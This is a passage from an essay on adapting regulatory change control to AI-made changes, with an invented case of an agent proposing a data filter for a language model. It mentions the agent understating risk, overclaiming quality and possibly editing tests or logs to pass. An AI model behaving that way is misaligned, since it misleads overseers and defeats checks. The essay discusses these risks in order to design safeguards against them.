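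Comparing each version with the original as well would stop the second update. By then the measured loss would be 6 points, and with a margin of error of about 5 points, the company could no longer rule out a loss of 10. This is why the FDA wants both comparisons. The law has a similar safeguard for new 510(k)s. A maker that cites a device with a plan as its precedent must compare its own device with that device as it was before any changes under the plan.

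The original version can become a poor standard, though. Scanners improve, treatments change and a hospital's patients get older, so the FDA also asks how makers will replace outdated test data. But a score of 44 per cent on new patients can't be compared with 41 per cent on the old ones, so the maker has to run the original version on the new patients too, and keep a working copy of it for as long as the plan lasts.

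### Which AI-made changes fit

An AI system can prepare a retrained model, run the tests and write the file under a plan like this, and people need to review the plan closely only once. That would save a great deal of reviewing time, but only for changes that someone can describe beforehand:

| AI-made change | Does it fit a plan? |
|---|---|
| Retrain the same model on new cases of the same kind | Yes, with fixed tests and pass limits |
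| Accept images from another scanner | Yes, if the scanner meets specifications in the plan |
| Add a type of network that the plan names, as Fibresolve did | Yes, with tests suited to it |
| Replace the model with a design the AI system has just invented | No, because nobody has considered how it might fail |
| Train the model towards a different objective | No, because the old tests may not measure the new risks |
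| Change the test cases, the pass limits or the plan | No, because the plan relies on them |

A plan can therefore sometimes cover a new architecture, but it cannot give open-ended permission to replace the model. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a November 2026 paper, makes the same distinction and states that an authorised plan is not blanket permission for "unrestricted model replacement".

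A change to a model's training objective can be harder to spot than a change to its architecture. If an AI system changes the objective so that it penalizes missed cases less than false alarms, the model may still have the same design, inputs and stated purpose. The company should therefore list the objective as fixed in the plan, and have a program check before each retraining that the objective to be used matches the approved one.

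For ordinary software, a plan could cover replacing an outdated command with a named alternative, or changing a setting within a tested range. It could not usefully cover "improvements to the dose calculation", because that phrase could describe either a rounding fix or a new formula, which need different tests.

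## Applying the procedure to an AI-made change

A company that changes its language model's training data may not learn the effects for months. An AI agent can write such a change in an afternoon, which makes it a useful case to follow through the whole procedure. The company, the agent and all the figures are invented.

### A new filter for training data

The company trains a language model that people use through a chat service. Before each training run, a program called a filter discards web text that looks useless, such as spam and repeated pages. The current version, filter 7, keeps 5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Training on them costs $3 million.

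An engineer asks an AI agent to cut that cost without making the model worse. The agent tries 12 filters and proposes filter 8, which keeps 4 trillion tokens and would lower the cost to about $2.4 million. The agent claims there will be no loss of quality.

If a factory turns its dryer back down to 50 °C, the next batch is as good as before, but restoring filter 7 would not repair a model already trained on filter 8's text. The company would have to go back to the old model or pay for another training run, so it has more reason than the factory to test the change on a small scale first.

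### The record

This is the file before the full training run. A field marked "unchanged" works as it does in at least one of the three industries. An "altered" field has different content or a different author, and a "new" one has no real counterpart.

| Field | Entry | Status | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Exact version of the agent, its instructions, and the engineer who set the task | Altered | Automatic log |
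| Trigger | Training costs $3 million a run; next year's budget allows $2.6 million | Unchanged | Person |
| Proposed change | Replace filter 7 (5 trillion tokens) with filter 8 (4 trillion) | Unchanged | Agent |
| Category | High, because training data is on the sensitive list and the text shrinks by more than 5 per cent. The agent suggested "medium". | Altered | Sorting program |
| Predicted effects | Cost of $2.5 million at most; no loss of quality | Unchanged | Agent, before the tests |
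| Rejected alternatives | Discard a random fifth of the text: same saving, but 1.4 points lower on practice questions. Keep filter 7: no saving. | Unchanged | Agent |
| Affected systems | The programs that remove personal data and test questions, and three products built on the model. The agent listed one product. | Altered | Program, then a person |
| User groups to check | People who write in other languages; people who make spelling mistakes | Altered | Person |
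| Linked tests and limits | T1: 20,000 unseen questions, less than 1 point lower. T2: none of those questions in the training text. T3: 2,000 dangerous requests, at most 10 more answered than before. | Unchanged | Person |
| Attempts | 12 filters tried on practice questions, one sent to T1. This is the third use of T1's questions, out of ten allowed. | New | Automatic log |
| Log references | A link from each figure to the command that produced it | Altered | Automatic log |
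| Agent's own account | "Filter 8 discards pages that add little information." Unverified. | New | Agent |
| Approver | Head of training data, who read the filter's code and 200 discarded pages | Unchanged | Person |
| Staged release | Six small trial models, one full training run, 5 per cent of users' questions for 14 days, then everyone | Altered | Person sets it, program enforces it |
| Effectiveness check | After 60 days: computing hours used, and share of answers that users mark as unhelpful | Unchanged | Program calculates, person signs |
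| Reversal | If the unhelpful share rises by more than 0.5 points overall or 2 points in a listed group, return to the old model and filter 7 | Altered | Person sets it, program carries it out |

Most of the form comes from the older industries, but the agent fills in only four of the sixteen fields. In triage, the sorting program has already overridden the agent's suggested category.

Comparing filter 8 with the alternatives tests its justification. Removing any text saves money, so the company needs to know whether the filter discards the right fifth. Discarding a random fifth instead is a fair comparison, and anyone can repeat it.

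T2 guards against a misleadingly good result. If filter 8 lets in a web page that contains the test questions and answers, the model can memorise them and score well without being any better.

The approver contributes most by reading 200 pages that filter 7 keeps and filter 8 discards. She finds that 31 are useful forum posts by people who spell badly. She doesn't reject the change, since the model may learn the same things from other pages, but she adds people who spell badly to the groups the company will check. The agent had no reason to list them, because every practice question was spelled correctly.

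She also keeps T3 where the agent can't read it. If the company later runs its agents on the new model, this agent will have chosen what its successor learned.

### When the result meets the criteria

The six trial models cost $10,000 each. The three trained with filter 7 score 61.8, 62.0 and 62.2 per cent on T1, and the three trained with filter 8 score 61.7, 61.9 and 62.1, an average loss of 0.1 points. Given the variation between runs, the true difference could be anything from a loss of about 0.6 points to a gain of about 0.4, so a loss of 1 point is unlikely. T2 finds no test questions in the text.

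These figures pass, but they don't show that no quality was lost. The approver adds a narrower claim, "no loss of 1 point or more on these questions", and leaves the agent's wording visible beside it, as ALCOA+ requires. She then permits the full run, which costs $2.43 million. The finished model scores 78.3 per cent on T1 and answers 17 of the dangerous requests, compared with 78.5 per cent and 15 for the old model.

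For the next 14 days, the new model answers 40,000 randomly chosen user questions, while the old model answers the other 760,000. Users mark 4.1 per cent of the new model's answers as unhelpful, against 4.0 per cent of the old model's. For questions with spelling mistakes, the figures are 6.4 and 6.0 per cent. Both differences are within the limits, so the company moves everyone to the new model.

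After 60 days the unhelpful share is still 4.1 per cent and, according to the records, the training run used 19 per cent fewer computing hours. The company counts hours as well as dollars because a fall in the price of computing would have made the run cheaper with either filter. The approver signs the effectiveness check and closes the file.

### When the result misses

Now suppose the trial models and the full run give the same figures, but the results from users' questions differ. Over the 14 days, users mark 4.3 per cent of the new model's answers as unhelpful, which is within the overall limit. But for questions with spelling mistakes, they mark 9.0 per cent as unhelpful, compared with 6.0 per cent for the old model.

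About 4,000 of the new model's 40,000 questions contained such mistakes. With that many, chance alone would usually move the figure by less than 1 point, so a rise of 3 points is almost certainly real. The program sends all questions back to the old model and sets the next training run to use filter 7, without anyone having to call a meeting first.

The company set a separate limit for questions with spelling mistakes so that a bad result in this group would count even if the average was good. That limit still applies if the agent replies, persuasively and correctly, that the average is within its limit and only a tenth of questions contain spelling mistakes. If managers think the saving is worth the loss, they can propose a higher limit as a new change, under their own names.

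The company has spent $2.43 million on a model it won't use. Filter 8 would have saved about $600,000 a run, so it would take the savings from four successful runs to cover the loss. The approver therefore adds misspelled questions to the tests for trial models, where finding the same fault should cost $60,000. When the agent proposes filter 9, which keeps the forum posts and saves $450,000, the new file lists filter 8 and its failure among the rejected alternatives.

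### Europe's draft rules for AI in drug factories

Medicines regulators don't supervise chat services, but *Annex 22*, a European draft from PIC/S on AI in drug factories, contains several of the same fields. The draft went out for comment in July 2025 and covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as one that rejects damaged tablets.

Under the draft, an expert on the process should set the pass limits before the test, at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. The test data should cover every relevant subgroup, and developers should not have had access to it. The company should record which data it used, when and how many times. The draft also advises against using generative AI to produce test data. After any change to the model, the system around it or the process, the company should decide whether to test again,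 and fully justify a decision not to.

The draft applies only to models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In non-critical applications, qualified staff should be responsible for making sure the output is suitable. An agent that proposes a new drying temperature is hard to classify, because its proposal is only a document but the temperature affects every tablet.

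The draft also says that if a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it should monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual task. Bhandari writes in Pharmaceutical Online that this is harder than testing the model, because most teams have much more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

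The final text may not keep the draft's ban on language models. The draft drew about 1,300 comments, and in February 2026 the European Medicines Agency expected to publish the final text by the end of the year (EMA, 2026, meeting notes). By April it had finished reviewing the comments. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that many respondents wanted the rules to depend on the risk of each use instead of prohibiting a technology.

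The agency took up the question at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July. It asked experts how reliably guardrails, meaning controls that block or flag bad output, can stop a language model's made-up data or wrong recommendations. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which "no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient" (EMA, *Good manufacturing practice*, 2026). Other questions were how guardrails can stay effective when the underlying model changes, and how a drug company can keep track of changes made by a cloud supplier. On 4 November 2026 the annex was still a consultation draft.

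American drug regulators have relied on existing rules, as in the Purolea letter. A lawyer quoted by Eglovitch said the letter doesn't mean the FDA is against AI. The law firm AGG takes the letter to mean companies can't rely on AI agents to identify the legal requirements that apply to them. The filter record follows the same principle because a program and a person, not the agent, complete the list of affected systems.

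### What American banks have instead

The Federal Reserve's guidance, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI, but it still applies to an ordinary statistical model that an agent has rewritten. If an agent rewrote a bank's mortgage model, a bank following the guidance would validate the new model. The guidance doesn't cover the agent's permissions, its logs or the number of versions it tried.

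When the agencies issued the guidance in April, they planned to ask banks about their use of generative and agentic AI "in the near future" (OCC, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported in June that the request for information was still planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December.

The OCC has given its examiners a framework, which it announced on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a recent executive order, the agency uses "super intelligence" for what the law calls artificial intelligence.

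The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure become more serious. It would classify an AI system by those consequences, by how much authority the bank gives the system and by how closely people oversee it, not by how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a short data filter belongs in the highest category.

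According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, a bank may document what an agent is for, what it may access and do, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may update this record after a material change. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The framework sets no requirements for banks.

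The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework. According to a footnote, a human reviewed, edited and approved the text. An electronic signature on a drug record would also have to include that person's name and the date.

State regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, have gone into similar detail. In September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). That month, a group of attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

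Complete public change procedures for AI agents are hard to find, whether from regulated companies or AI laboratories. The published examples, such as the Bloomberg team's limit on the size of pull requests, are single rules that don't cover a change from proposal to closure.

### The case against borrowing the procedure

A sceptic could accept every figure in the filter case and still think the procedure belongs in a drug factory.

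A tablet's specification requires it to contain a stated dose and dissolve within a stated time, and both requirements will probably be the same next year. Nobody can write such a specification for a chat model, and the people who train it want it to do things that no earlier version could. Change control keeps a product in its validated state, whereas a research team wants to change its model as fast as it can, often without knowing which measure will matter. On this view, a limit of 1 point on 20,000 questions is precise but arbitrary.

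This objection is largely right about research. A company should not apply change control to experiments as long as they stay within a computing budget and nobody outside the team uses the results. The objection is weaker once a model reaches the public, because the company can judge a new version against the previous one. Banks have no specification for a correct mortgage model either, so they compare a model's predictions with later defaults. Imvaria stated in advance how much worse its new lung software was allowed to be than the old version.

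But many answers in a chat are never checked against an outcome, whereas borrowers eventually repay or default, and surgeons can take a tissue sample. Users may prefer a pleasant wrong answer to a correct one, so the share of answers they mark as unhelpful is a poor measure of accuracy. The procedure can show that a new model is no worse on the measures the company chose, but for a general-purpose model those measures leave out a great deal.

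The lack of outside inspectors and penalties is a more serious difference. The company in the filter case could ignore its own limits and delete the record, and no outsider would know.

Inspection doesn't guarantee that the procedure works. JPMorgan approved its faulty model even though supervisors expected effective challenge. But Purolea might have kept shipping drugs from an unvalidated process if investigators had not come.

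Without an inspector, the procedure is voluntary, and a company has more reason to follow it strictly when a bad change would hurt the company itself. The company loses $2.43 million if filter 8 fails, so it has a good reason to run T1 honestly. If the new model gives dangerous instructions to a stranger, the harm falls mostly on other people, so the company has less reason to be strict about T3, even though the public needs that test most.

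AI also makes paperwork quick to produce. When a production manager had to spend two days on an impact assessment, the document at least showed that somebody had thought about the change. An agent can write forty pages in a minute that address every heading, cite every procedure and anticipate every objection, without having checked anything. If regulators or managers respond by adding fields, the agent can fill those in without checking anything either.

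That is a good argument against relying on prose fields, and the packaging-site tool and the experiments with hints support it, but it is a much weaker argument against the rest of the filter record. The agent can't get a good score on questions it has never seen just by writing a convincing document, if a separate program runs the test. It also can't hide 11 failed filters if it has no permission to edit the log. These protections depend on people setting the permissions correctly, because an agent that can change the test program can produce any result as well as any document.

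Competition may push companies to skip or weaken even a well-designed procedure. Suppose the trial models take three days, the approver's review takes one and the release to 5 per cent of users takes 14. The procedure then adds 18 days, which is a fifth of the cycle if rivals release a new model every three months. A company that skips the wait could win customers with a model that is no better. Managers will notice this risk before they notice the users with bad spelling. They may label the next filter an emergency to avoid the wait, or shorten the 14 days to two.

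The fear is reasonable, since JPMorgan's reviewers also hurried under pressure. A company can shorten the delay by approving a class of changes in advance, as a PCCP does. For example, after several successful filters, it could let any filter that removes less than 5 per cent of the text go ahead if it passes T1, T2 and T3. It can also set the training software to block a full run until the trial results are in the file, so that anyone who wants to skip them must override the software and leave a record.

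The procedure would not stop a chief executive who is determined to release first, but it would later show who made that decision and which tests were missing, which may make some managers hesitate. Only a rule that also binds the company's rivals would remove the advantage of skipping the wait.

### What is worth having without an inspector

Some parts of the procedure are useful to a company even if nobody outside reads the file, so a company that faked them would mostly be deceiving itself. Unseen test questions and predictions stored in advance let it check whether a change really saves money without making the model worse. Counting attempts keeps it from mistaking a lucky result for progress. Logs help engineers find the cause of a fault, and comparing small trial models is much cheaper than discovering a problem in a finished one.

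Staged release with an automatic return to the old model is worth having because it limits the harm from faults that nobody predicted and doesn't depend on a busy manager admitting a mistake. But the company has to pay to keep the old model running, and the automatic return works only for harms that show up in the figures within 14 days.

Other parts of the procedure lose most of their value. The company learns little from a long impact assessment written by the agent unless a program or a person has checked it. A signature from someone without the time or the power to refuse is no better in an AI laboratory than in a drug factory, and at the laboratory no investigator will ask the signer to explain it. The company is also less likely to record candid reasons for rejecting a safety proposal, or any reasons at all, if it expects that only a court might read them.

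A company could have an outside tester do part of an inspector's job by holding the questions for T1 and T3. The training software would send the tester each prediction before the test and each finished model afterwards, and the tester would publish any result that missed its limit. The company could no longer change a limit quietly or repeat a test until the model passed. But it would still choose and pay the tester, and it could hire a more lenient one the following year.
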